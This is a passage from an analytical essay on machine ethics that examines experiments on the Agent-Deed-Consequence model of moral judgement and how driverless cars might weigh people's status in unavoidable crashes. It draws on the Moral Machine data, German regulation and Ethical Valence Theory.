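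In the gunshot case, the system may have no agent to evaluate. Dubljević asks whether it would be reasonable for an AI to send an armed police team to a business because of a noise that turned out not to be a gunshot. When the sensor picks up the noise, nobody knows whether there is a gunman, so the agent and the deed are both in doubt. Shussett and Dubljević propose treating smart cities, and teams of humans and AI systems, as group agents, so the agent could instead be the city. We could then ask whether the city was being reckless, but this gives "agent" yet another meaning.

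Deontic logic is good at stating firm rules but less good at settling conflicts between them. If two ambulances reach a junction from different roads, each ought to get a green light under the simple rule, but they cannot both have one. Standard deontic logic does not allow two obligations that cannot both be met, so the programmer has to add an exception or a ranking. A weighted sum could settle the conflict by comparing how urgently each patient needs help. But it might also give the green light to the driver with fake emergency lights if enough people were waiting behind him. A city would probably want both, using the logic to exclude illegitimate requests and the sum to choose among the legitimate ones.

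In the university's release, Shussett says the model can address the full scope of ethical questions these technologies raise, while the paper's abstract claims only that it addresses a significant portion of those about smart cities. Both claims are hard to assess until someone tests the model in a working system. NC State (2023) reported a plan to collect judgements from thousands of people, use them to create algorithms for vehicles, and test how those algorithms performed. In June 2025, NC State (2025) was still describing a method for collecting that data, which the researchers had tried on philosophers. The October release on smart cities gave simulations across several technologies as the next step. Five years earlier, NC State had quoted Dubljević calling for vigorous simulation testing before any supposedly ethical vehicle regularly shared the road with people.

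## Do people judge as the Agent-Deed-Consequence model predicts?

The ADC model's central prediction is that people will find a situation more acceptable when the agent is good rather than bad, the deed right rather than wrong, and the consequences good rather than bad. Most theories on which all three factors matter predict the same, so confirming it mainly counts against theories on which only one of them does. Cases in which the factors conflict are more informative, because the published versions of the rule make different predictions about them.

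Four papers, all co-authored by Dubljević, report experiments designed to test the model. Participants read or watched a short story and rated from 1 to 10 how morally acceptable the main character's conduct was. The agent, the deed and the outcome could each be good or bad, so every story had eight versions. A factor's main effect is the difference between the average rating when it is good and the average when it is bad.

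### A lie about syphilis and a hijacked plane

Dubljević and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2018. In their low-stakes story, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The man has been either loyal to his wife or cheating on her, and he either tells her about the doctor's suspicion or lies. Two weeks later, either he turns out to be healthy, or he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms.

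In the first experiment, 525 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, rated all eight versions. Telling the truth raised the rating by 4.44 points, loyalty by 1.86 and a good outcome by 0.55. People who see every version may work out what the researchers are varying, so in the second experiment 786 people read only one version each. The factors ranked in the same order, with effects of 4.17, 2.05 and 1.21.

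Those 786 people also read one version of a high-stakes story. A jewel thief hijacks a small plane, and a martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels. He either calms the thief or cripples him with a blow to the neck, and as a result the passengers and pilot either live or die. This time the outcome mattered most (2.93 points), followed by the deed (1.46) and the motive (0.50).

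Adding up the coefficients in the paper's full statistical models gives the average rating for each version in the second experiment:

| Agent | Deed | Outcome | Syphilis | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Good | Good | Bad | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Good | Bad | Good | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Bad | Good | Good | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Good | Bad | Bad | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Bad | Good | Bad | 4.7 | 6.5 |
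| Bad | Bad | Good | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Bad | Bad | Bad | 1.9 | 4.1 |

For a good agent, a bad deed and a good outcome, the model's formula predicts a positive verdict. On a scale with a midpoint of 5.5, this is right for the plane (8.3) but wrong for the lie (4.3). The conjunctive version does worse. An instructor who wants the jewels and cripples the thief has a bad motive and does a bad deed, yet people rate him 7.7 if everyone survives.

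Dubljević and colleagues also found interactions. For example, telling the truth improved the rating of a loyal husband more than that of an unfaithful one. But the interactions explained little more of the variation in ratings. A simple sum accounted for about 47% of the variation for the syphilis story, and including every interaction raised this to 51%. For the plane story, the figures were 34% and 35%. So an additive rule fits the averages fairly well, provided it uses different weights for the two stories.

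This doesn't show that individuals add the factors together. If half the participants cared only about the deed and the other half only about the outcome, the averages would look additive even though nobody combined the two. The first experiment could have tested this, because each person rated all eight versions, but the paper reports only pooled estimates.

It is also unclear why the weights changed. Dubljević and colleagues suggest that the stakes may be the reason, but acknowledge that something else about the stories could explain it. One difference is that the instructor's choice leads to the deaths or the rescue, whereas nothing the husband tells his wife affects whether he has caught syphilis from the needle. People may have given his test result little weight because he didn't cause it.

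### A dose of speed before a meeting

In *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, Sattler, Dubljević and Racine (2023) tested the model on 1,349 employed people from a representative panel of the German population. Each read one version of a story about Alexandra, who is known for being either dedicated or lazy. She prepares for a team meeting either by reading about customers and market demand or by taking a small dose of speed, an illegal amphetamine. Her group's ideas then turn out much better or much worse than the other groups' ideas.

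Reading instead of taking speed raised the rating by 3.14 points, a good outcome raised it by about 1.27, and dedication raised it by 0.51. The outcome figure is based on the assumption that the paper's table swaps a mean with its standard deviation, because the printed mean is inconsistent with the overall average.

These main effects are misleading because the factors interacted strongly. If Alexandra took the drug, the fitted rating stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 regardless of her character or the outcome. If she read the documents, it ranged from 4.1 when she was lazy and her group did badly to 7.5 when she was dedicated and her group did well. Good results didn't raise the ratings for taking the drug, even though those ratings were low enough to have plenty of room to rise.

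If character and outcome have no effect once she has taken the drug, no rescaling can turn these ratings into a sum. People's judgements seem closer to the rescue robot's repaired formula, which rules out certain deeds and weighs the factors only for the rest. But people did not treat every bad deed this way. On the plane, saving everyone added 3.6 points to the rating of a greedy instructor who crippled the thief.

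When a dedicated Alexandra read the documents but her group's ideas turned out worse, participants gave her only 5.1, although reading market research is not immoral. Some may have been rating how well the day went, or how good an employee she was, rather than whether she had done anything wrong.

Sattler and colleagues also asked whether participants would want to work with Alexandra. The outcome made a larger difference to these answers, 1.86 points, perhaps because people choosing a colleague care about results even when the results don't affect whether the colleague behaved acceptably.

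### Traffic in text and on video

For *Morality on the road*, published in 2025, 274 philosophers with at least a master's degree each read one version of two traffic stories. In the first, a caring or abusive parent is late for the school run and reaches a yellow light. The parent stops or speeds up to beat the red, and the child gets to school on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the second, a man who is kind or hostile to a stray dog is driving his disabled mother's cat to the vet. He obeys or ignores a stop sign, then arrives safely or causes an accident.

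Obeying the rules raised the rating by 2.73 points, and a good outcome raised it by 1.08. Good character raised it by about 2.07, a figure inferred from the reported test statistic. Nearly all of these effects came from the school run story. The statistical model explained about half of the variation in ratings of that story but only 8% for the cat story, which was no better than chance, so the researchers repeated their analysis without the cat story.

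In that second analysis, stopping at the light raised the rating by 3.2 points for a caring parent and 1.8 for an abusive one. This is an interaction on the original scale, but stopping multiplied the rating by between 1.6 and 1.7 in both cases, so taking logarithms would remove most of the interaction. Unlike the workplace result, this one gives little reason to reject an additive rule.

*Goodness behind a wheel*, from September 2026, reused both stories, including the cat. For its first study, the researchers emailed nearly 4,000 people who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. They received 796 responses and kept 457 after excluding incomplete surveys, people who gave almost the same answer throughout, and suspected bots. Of these ethicists, 231 read the stories and 226 watched computer-generated videos of them.

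Across both groups, good character raised the rating by 2.39 points and a good outcome by 1.05. Obeying the traffic rules had no detectable overall effect because it raised ratings by 1.66 points among ethicists who watched the videos and lowered them by 1.37 among those who read the text. Character also mattered much more in the videos than in the text, while the outcome mattered a lot in the text and hardly at all in the videos.

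The second study put 146 students in a room with a 360-degree screen. It added three stories, about a cow in the road, an ambulance on a narrow mountain road, and a fire marshal at a riot. Each student rated 15 clips. In ratings of what was acceptable to them personally, character made a difference of 3.27 points, rule-keeping 0.88 and outcome 0.73. The differences were similar for what was acceptable for society, at 2.83, 0.90 and 0.83.

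| Story and participants | Agent | Deed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis, 525 online workers | 1.86 | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Syphilis, 786 online workers | 2.05 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
| Plane, the same 786 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.93 |
| Workplace, 1,349 employed Germans | 0.51 | 3.14 | 1.27 |
| Traffic in text, 274 philosophers | 2.07 | 2.73 | 1.08 |
| Traffic in text, 231 ethicists | 1.06 | −1.37 | 1.97 |
| Traffic on video, 226 ethicists | 3.72 | 1.66 | 0.13 |
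| Traffic in an immersive room, 146 students | 3.27 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The results support the model's basic prediction, except that rule-keeping has a negative effect in text and outcome has a negligible effect on video. They don't support any particular set of weights, because each factor has the largest effect in at least two of the eight rows.

The negative effect is the strangest result. The researchers suggest that readers may have seen ignoring a stop sign as a breach of convention, which mattered little compared with the driver's character and the outcome. That could explain a null effect, but not why breaking the rules improved the ratings. It also doesn't explain why philosophers reading almost the same text a year earlier preferred rule-keeping by 2.73 points. The two results are 4.1 points apart on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers say they have no compelling explanation. Before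 anyone builds a theory on the reversal, somebody should check the raw data for a simple error, such as swapped labels, and then rerun the text version.

The effect of video is easier to understand. Both films open with a striking display of cruelty, by a parent to a child or by a man to a dog. The researchers think this may have distracted viewers from a collision in which nobody died. Video is more realistic than text in some ways, but whoever makes it has to decide how long the abuse lasts and how loud the crash is. Changing either could change how important character and outcome appear to be.

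### How the design affects the weights

The size of an effect depends on how far apart the good and bad versions of a factor are. An abusive parent is much worse than a caring one, but speeding up at a yellow light is only slightly worse than stopping. If the researchers had compared a patient parent with an irritable one, and stopping for children at a crossing with driving through them, the deed would probably have had the larger effect. So the traffic studies show that extreme differences in character affect ratings, but not that character generally matters more than rules. *Goodness behind a wheel* acknowledges that its character cues may have exaggerated the agent's influence and proposes subtler ones, such as driving style.

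The drivers in both traffic papers were also human. People can dislike how a driverless car drives without believing it is cruel, but the car cannot have a history of child abuse, as a human driver can. The stakes were also low, and the plane story suggests that weights can change when lives are at risk. Participants learned the outcome, whereas a car has to act on the probability of a collision. *Morality on the road* notes that knowing the outcome can distort how people judge the agent, because an unlucky driver may seem more reckless than a lucky one who took the same risk.

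Another problem with the immersive study is that it used only six of the eight combinations. It left out the all-good and all-bad cases, the two about which all versions of the ADC model agree. A model with every interaction has eight unknown numbers: a baseline, three main effects, three two-way interactions and a three-way interaction. Six average ratings can't determine all eight, or even all three two-way interactions. The study therefore can't establish whether the factors' effects are additive, and the main effects it reports assume that they are.

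Dubljević and colleagues wrote seven stories for the 2018 paper and discarded five. One was implausible, two confused people, and two failed a check of whether participants saw the bad versions of the agent, deed and outcome as morally worse than the good ones. This screening is sensible, but it means the model was tested only on stories whose three components were already easy to tell apart and evaluate.

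Theriault and Young (2018) make the more general point that statistics averaged over a few stories apply only to those stories, however many people take part. To generalise, researchers have to analyse the stories as a random sample from a larger population of stories. With between one and five stories per experiment, the ADC studies provide little evidence about moral judgement in general. The failure of the cat story shows how much the results can depend on which stories are used.

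### Do rival theorists really agree?

Neither traffic paper found that people who favour virtue ethics, deontology or consequentialism give the factors significantly different weights. Both present this as encouraging for anyone designing vehicles that people with different moral theories can accept.

But the questionnaire behind this result measures how important it is to people whether those involved had good motives, respected rules, caused suffering and so on, not which theory people believe. When Dubljević and colleagues tried an earlier version on philosophers, the scores correlated at only 0.40 to 0.48 with the theories the philosophers said they held.

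The group labels in *Morality on the road* are especially doubtful. A clustering program sorted the philosophers into 159 "virtue ethicists", 78 "utilitarians" and 37 "deontologists". On average, the virtue ethicists cared more about rules than the deontologists did, and more about consequences than the utilitarians did. They look more like people who agreed with most of the questionnaire. *Goodness behind a wheel* instead compared each person's scores with those of the other participants, so an ethicist could count as a deontologist by caring a little more about rules than her colleagues did, even if she cared most about consequences.

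The second study in *Goodness behind a wheel* provides better evidence that the groups weigh the factors alike. The groups differed in their overall personal ratings, but a Bayesian comparison favoured, by about 63 to 1, a model in which changing the version of a story had the same effect on every group. Yet the students labelled deontologists seemed to prefer drivers who broke the rules, by 0.39 points.

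The missing combinations could explain this. Among the six that remained, only one of the three rule-keeping versions had a good driver, compared with two of the three rule-breaking ones. The same was true of good outcomes. Using the effects reported for all students, a comparison that ignored this imbalance would subtract a third of the effects of character and outcome from the effect of rule-keeping:

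0.88 − (3.27 + 0.73)/3 ≈ −0.45

Rule-breaking would then appear about 0.45 points better, even though the students preferred rule-keeping. If the researchers didn't adjust the group comparison for this, the rebellious deontologists may not be a real group.

Even if the groups give the factors the same average weights, members of the same group may disagree. *Morality on the road* reports more variation within the groups than between them, so two utilitarians could give the same parent very different ratings. Some evidence also suggests that moral preferences matter when the stakes are higher. In the plane story, people who cared more about consequences responded more strongly to whether everyone survived. A one standard deviation increase in that preference added almost a point to the effect of the outcome.

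The traffic studies show that ethicists who emphasise consequences still consider a driver's cruelty when they rate a journey. They may not be applying their theories to the stories, or they may think the question is about more than whether the driving was permissible.

### What other psychologists have found

No outside group appears to have published a direct experimental test of the ADC model. Dubljević and colleagues cited *Cognitive Psychological Support for the ADC Model of Moral Judgment* (Bialek, Terbeck and Handley, 2014), a commentary on the original 2014 article in *AJOB Neuroscience*, as an example of indirect support, in which the model explains findings after the fact. The four papers also do not test the claim that people replace one hard question with three easy ones, because they measure the final rating and not how people reach it.

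Other psychologists have studied the same factors, though. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, varied what agents wanted, what they believed, and whether they caused harm. Judgements of whether an act was wrong or permissible depended mainly on the agent's mental state, while judgements of blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused the harm. For example, someone who serves a guest nuts without knowing about his allergy has probably done nothing wrong, but people may still blame her somewhat if he ends up in hospital.

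A recent review (Kupfer et al., 2026, *Mental states*) extends this point to praise and judgements of character, which also give different weights to mental states and outcomes. Participants in the ADC experiments were asked how acceptable the conduct was, taking all circumstances into account. Some may have answered as if the question were about wrongness and others as if it were about blame, which might explain some of the inconsistency in the effect of outcomes. However, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) point to several studies in which outcomes influenced adults' moral judgements even when nobody meant any harm.

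How much intention matters also depends on the kind of act. Young and Saxe (2011) found that it matters less for violations of purity, such as incest, than for harm. This may help explain why nothing could redeem Alexandra after she took speed. Sattler and colleagues suggest that people see drug-taking as morally tainting whatever the intention behind it.

The mental states Cushman studied, wanting or expecting the harm one causes, are different from the ADC model's agent component. The abusive parent doesn't want to crash, and the abuse has nothing to do with the decision to speed up at the light. So Cushman's results don't explain why the parent's character had such a large effect on ratings of the drive.

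Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier offer a better explanation in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* (2015). They argue that people often want to know what someone is like and treat acts as evidence about that, so judgements of the act and the person can differ. In an earlier experiment by Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier, participants thought it was worse for a man to beat up his girlfriend than her cat, but thought that the man who beat the cat had the worse character. Cruelty to an animal seems to reveal a lot about character, and one of the driving videos opens with a man being violent to a dog. Viewers who gave him a low rating may have been condemning his character rather than the way he drove to the vet.

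Researchers could test this by asking separately whether the driving was permissible, how much the driver was to blame, and what sort of person he was. If character affected only the answers about blame and the person, ordinary judgement would resemble Thomson's view that a bad motive makes someone a worse person without making the act impermissible. If character also affected whether people thought the driving was permissible, common opinion would give McMahan more support. The existing ratings are consistent with either result.

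There is also evidence that the three components are not independent. In *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, Cushman (2015) agrees that people respond to mental states, actions and consequences, but describes them as links in a causal chain. People also reason backwards from consequences to mental states. According to Kupfer et al., a bad outcome can change what people think was in the agent's mind, so changing only the consequences in a story may also change the agent component.

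Differences between deeds can work in the same way. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge actions more harshly than omissions mainly because they see actions as causing the harm. People also judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect, mainly because they see it as more intentional. Part of people's apparent reaction to the push from the footbridge may therefore be a reaction to the pusher's perceived intention. A model that gives the push one penalty as a deed and another for the intention behind it could count that reaction twice.

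## How should the status of those affected count?

In the experiments on the ADC model, the researchers varied who acted, what that person did and how it turned out, but not who got hurt. The tram controller has to consider who could get hurt, because her lever may send the tram towards a bystander, the saboteur who released it, or a dog, and few people would treat all three alike.

"Status" can mean moral status, liability or social traits. Moral status depends on what is affected, such as a person, an animal or an object. Liability depends on what a person has done to bring about the danger. Social traits include age, sex, wealth and occupation. An elderly surgeon who steps into the road against a red light has the moral status of a person, some responsibility for the danger, and social traits, including age and occupation, that a machine might take into account. The arguments for counting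 each are so different that a single "status" score would hide most of the disagreement.

### Persons, animals and objects

Most people would want the controller to send the tram towards a dog if it would otherwise hit a person. One explanation is that a person loses more by dying, because people have plans, friendships and an understanding of their own future. Another is that people have rights that dogs lack. Peter Singer and other critics reply that species alone is no better a reason than race or sex for discounting a being's interests. Their argument is strongest for pain, since a dog's broken leg may hurt as much as a person's.

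The two explanations imply different choices when there are many dogs. The controller should let one person die to save 101 dogs if a dog's life counts for a hundredth of a person's, but not if a person has a right that no number of animals can outweigh. Footbridge cases also distinguish the explanations. Someone who would readily divert the tram towards a dog, but hesitates to throw the dog in front of it, seems to think that even a dog has some claim against being used.

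The status of objects is easier to settle, because damage to a wall matters only to people who care about the wall. A designer still has to decide whether to count that damage, because a car that gives property no value would destroy a medieval shrine to spare its passenger a bruise.

### What has the saboteur lost?

McMahan developed an influential account of how a person's conduct changes their claims against being harmed in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005) and *Killing in War* (2009). On this account, a person who is liable to defensive harm is not wronged by it. A person is liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm to someone else, and harming them is a necessary and proportionate way to avert it.

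The saboteur is clearly liable to harm because he released the tram, so he can't complain if the controller diverts it towards him to save the five. But being liable doesn't mean he deserves to suffer. If the controller could stop the tram with a brake, killing the saboteur would achieve nothing, and he would have the same claim to his life as anyone else. Once the danger had passed, his liability would not be a reason to make him wait longer for an ambulance either.

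This also explains why the number of wrongdoers matters less than the number of bystanders. If ten saboteurs released the tram together, each is responsible for the threat, and it is not obvious that ten saboteurs have a complaint that one would lack. A machine that only gave a saboteur's life a lower value would change its answer once there were enough saboteurs. The same is true of a machine that gave a lower value to the lives of the attackers in Dubljević's truck.

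McMahan thinks a person can be liable to be killed without being at fault. He imagines a conscientious driver who maintains her car and drives carefully, but whose car veers towards a pedestrian because of a freak event. McMahan thinks she is liable, since she chose an activity she knew could occasionally kill someone. Critics find it harsh that taking a tiny, ordinary risk could make someone lose her protection against being killed. If McMahan is right, the passenger who sends a driverless car on a journey may also have a weaker claim to protection than a pedestrian just standing on the pavement.

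Jaywalkers are harder to classify than saboteurs, because the label "jaywalker" covers cases that call for different judgements. A woman who crosses against the lights mainly endangers herself. If the car can avoid her only by hitting a man waiting at the kerb, there is a reason not to swerve, because she is responsible for the collision and he isn't. But if swerving would only bruise the passenger's shoulder, killing the jaywalker would be out of all proportion to what she did. A six-year-old who chases a ball into the road may hardly be responsible at all.

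Breaking a safety rule does not always create liability. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss Noah Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the helmeted rider would probably do less harm, but it would penalise him for being careful and give other riders a reason not to wear helmets. Hitting the other rider might look like punishment for breaking the law. McMahan's account does not support that punishment, because riding without a helmet does not threaten anyone else.

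### Should a child come before a surgeon?

The usual argument for counting age is that a child has more life to lose. If a child of ten would live another seventy years and a woman of eighty another ten, the child would lose seven times as many years by dying. But a controller that added up years of life would then let six eighty-year-olds die to save one child. Many people would choose the child over one old woman but not over six. They may think age should only break a tie between equal numbers of people.

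Occupation can also matter because of its consequences. A surgeon may go on to save other people, so if she dies, others may die too. But the same argument applies to other people, so a machine that used it consistently would have to estimate how useful everyone on the track was going to be. People without impressive jobs could reasonably resent this. It is hard to think of a similar argument for preferring women to men, or athletes to people who are overweight.

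People who reject all such distinctions can accept that deaths differ in their consequences. They object because they think each person has an equal claim to protection from a machine that everyone has to share the road with. A family may grieve more for a child than for a grandparent, but that doesn't mean the grandparent should face a greater risk when crossing the road.

### Forty million choices

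In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked the public about all three kinds of status. Their website, which opened in June 2016, showed visitors a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone. It collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each dilemma had two outcomes, and visitors clicked on the one they preferred. In each outcome, one group of one to five characters would die and another would live. There were 20 possible characters, including babies, executives, homeless people, dogs and criminals. Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and the other 12 covered species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. The program also varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians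 were crossing legally.

The main measure was how much an attribute changed the probability of being spared, averaged over everything else. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the results for all nine attributes. The conversion in the last column of the table is not from that chapter. If one of two groups must die, their chances of being spared add up to 1, so an effect of 0.58 means about 79% against 21%.

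| Preference | Effect | Approximate share spared |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

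The pets survived in about a fifth of these contests, so the effect of moral status was weaker than one might expect. Some visitors may have preferred to save the pets. Others may have followed a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on, a strategy that Awad and colleagues mention as a possibility.

Awad and colleagues also used a clustering program to sort the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three groups. The "Western" cluster included North America and much of Europe, the "Eastern" cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" cluster included Latin America and France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference than the others for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

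Some differences correlated with countries' cultures, economies and institutions. People in more individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving the larger group. People in countries with more economic inequality showed a bigger gap in how they treated rich and poor characters. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, perhaps because they were used to seeing people break the rules. This makes it harder to treat crossing illegally as a universal sign of irresponsibility.

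Awad and colleagues warned that their respondents, who were volunteers, might not represent their countries. The dilemmas also assumed that the car knew who everyone was and who would die. Awad and colleagues did not think that policymakers had to follow the results, but they warned of a strong backlash the first time a car with no special rule for children sacrificed children.

### What if people may refuse to choose?

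When a survey only asks whether to kill men or women, respondents can't easily say that gender shouldn't matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) therefore let some participants choose to treat both groups equally. Their first study included 2,352 people from the United States and Britain. When forced to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available.

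The effect on age was smaller but still large. Paulo and colleagues report that 96.1% saved children over elderly people when forced to choose, but only 22.2% did so when they could choose equality. They suspect the wording exaggerated this drop. The equality option was the only one that did not mention killing, so participants may have imagined that nobody would die. When Bigman and Gray changed the wording in a second study of 843 Americans, 38.8% wanted to save the young and 61.1% wanted to treat both ages equally. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%).

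Lawfulness was the exception. In the second study, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law, even though they could have chosen to treat everyone equally. So the public, like philosophers, seems to care about the distinction between conduct and social traits, though only a small majority wanted the car to act on it.

The figures for saving more lives are in dispute. According to Paulo and colleagues, 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted to save the larger group and 17.9% chose equality. A later book by Paulo and Kirchmair repeats these figures, but Hölzer (2025), who reviews that book in *Enter Technico*, thinks they are reversed. In their summary, Bigman and Gray call lawfulness the only substantial difference from their first study, in which 60% chose to save more lives. A drop to 17.9% would surely have been another, so the summary fits Paulo and colleagues'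 figures better.

In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car whose decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, to one that also used personal features. But the second car used age, gender and status together, so someone who wanted to protect children but objected to ranking people by wealth would have had to choose the first.

Awad and colleagues replied with unpublished data from their website, where visitors could move sliders to correct the preferences implied by their choices. Paulo and colleagues report that over 99% of the 585,531 people offered the sliders moved at least one. Strong preferences remained, including those for the young and the law-abiding, but people often moved the sliders for weak preferences, such as those based on gender, to the middle. Paulo and colleagues think the sliders may understate support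 for equality, because people don't like to contradict choices they have just made.

They also point out that "treat equally" is ambiguous. It could mean that the car ignores who people are and stays in its lane, or that it chooses at random. A random choice would kill the larger group half the time, which almost nobody wants. The forced choices show what people would prefer if the car had to discriminate, and Bigman and Gray's studies suggest that many would rather it didn't. Neither method shows whether discrimination would be fair.

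### The German rule and later law

In 2017, the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gave human life priority over animal life (rule 7) and prohibited "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents (rule 9). In rule 9, the commission also left open whether a car may be programmed to reduce the number of casualties, and it barred people involved in creating traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

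The commission therefore treated the three kinds of status differently. It counted moral status, ranking people strictly above animals, and disregarded social traits. It counted conduct at least to the extent that someone on the pavement has a stronger claim than someone who has chosen to travel by car. This fits McMahan's view of the conscientious driver quite well, but the rule does not specify how to treat a pedestrian who creates the danger by running into the road.

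Germany put much of this into law in its 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving. As Hölzer describes it, the Act requires a car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm, with human life as the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. Crossing against a red light does not seem to be a personal characteristic, so the Act may leave more room for considering liability than age.

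International rules concentrate on the manoeuvre. United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car while a person stays ready to take over. It allows a car to swerve away from an imminent collision only if:

- swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking
- it does not cause a collision with someone else in the car's predicted path
- it does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard

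A car that followed these conditions would never choose a new victim. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral student, argues that all driverless cars should brake by default. He says they can't reliably recognise age, gender or social status, and that swerving exposes other people to dangers the car can't predict. His rule would make most disputes about status irrelevant in a crash. But it would sometimes let five people in the road die when the car could have hit one person instead. Thomson's later view of the bystander would also allow this.

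### How does Ethical Valence Theory rank people?

Evans and colleagues wanted a car that could respond to both moral claims and public opinion. Their Ethical Valence Theory gives everyone on the road a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger when the injury would be worse. Each person also has a valence, which represents how socially acceptable it is to satisfy their claim. A "moral profile" determines how the car resolves conflicts between its passengers and everyone else.

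The theory does not prescribe which features affect a person's valence. In the paper's example, which draws on the Moral Machine results, the order from highest to lowest is:

1. pedestrians up to 18 years old
2. pedestrians of 65 or over
3. vehicle passengers up to 18
4. vehicle passengers of 65 or over
5. other adult pedestrians
6. other adult passengers

When vehicles carry several people, the one with more high-ranking people takes precedence. A car carrying a child and an elderly person therefore outranks a car carrying a child and two other adults, even though it carries fewer people. Social traits also count for more than physical exposure, so a child strapped into a car outranks a 40-year-old on foot. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the German rule seems to exclude age, which would leave only categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

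The car uses this order only when every available action would break one of its basic duties, which are to protect its passengers, protect other road users and obey traffic law. It first works out how suddenly each collision would change each person's velocity. For two vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ and velocities v₁ and v₂, the velocity after impact is

v_f = (m₁v₁ + m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

For a pedestrian, the model assumes that the car doesn't slow down at all and that the pedestrian is thrown forward at the car's speed. The harm to person k is then

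h_k = c_k × |v_f − v_k|

where c_k represents how vulnerable that person is. It equals 1/(1 − P), and P is the probability of a serious injury. Since a car may not end up where it aims, the model multiplies the harm in each possible result by the probability of that result and adds these up to get the expected harm.

Evans and colleagues describe two profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this would put its passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this would put someone of higher valence at severe risk. A crash into the front of a vehicle counts as severe if it changes the velocity by more than 7.78 metres per second, and the threshold for a collision with a pedestrian is 6.94 metres per second.

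### One child, two cars and a wall

In the paper's worked example, a driverless car is carrying a child and two adults. It can swerve left into a car containing a child and an elderly person, go straight on and hit a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence, followed by the other car and then the driverless car. At 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour, the expected harms are:

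| Action | Driverless car | Other car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the other car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| Hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| Hit the wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |

For example, if the car tries to hit the wall, it has a 0.8 chance of doing so. Hitting the wall would cause the passengers a harm of 15.80, so their expected harm is 12.64. The child pedestrian still has an expected harm of 1.57, because there is a 0.1 chance that the car will hit the child by mistake.

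Under risk-averse altruism, the car hits the child because both ways of avoiding the child would put the passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it hits the wall because protecting the passengers would put someone of higher valence at severe risk. At half the speed, neither collision is severe, so the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the child.

So each profile prioritises the party it favours in minor crashes but not in serious ones. Evans and colleagues defend altruism with a limit because passengers might accept some injury for others but not death. That is reasonable, but a buyer who chose "altruism" might be surprised that her car would run over a child at 54 kilometres per hour to keep her from hitting a wall.

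The harm figures are also rough, as Evans and colleagues admit. Hitting the wall changes the car's velocity by 14.2 metres per second, and the resulting harm of 15.80 implies a vulnerability factor of about 1.11. By the paper's formula, that corresponds to a serious injury probability of about 10%, the same probability it gives for a frontal crash at 7.78 metres per second. The pedestrian's factor is also about 1.11, so at this speed the calculation gives a child on foot about the same vulnerability as a belted passenger inside a car.

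Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, offer several other ways of using valences. In one, the car multiplies each road user's expected harm by a valence weight w and takes the action with the smallest total:

Σ w_k × h_k

The later paper does not apply this rule to the earlier example, but doing so shows that the outcome depends on whether each vehicle or each passenger counts as one road user. If each vehicle counts once and all the weights are 1, the totals are 23.71 for hitting the other car, 16.71 for the child and 14.21 for the wall, so the car should hit the wall. If each passenger counts separately, and people in the same vehicle are assumed to suffer the same harm, the totals become 52.87, 23.31 and 39.49, so the car should hit the child. The pedestrian would need a weight of more than about 2.5, with everyone else's still at 1, for the car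 to hit the wall instead.

### Spreading risk before a crash

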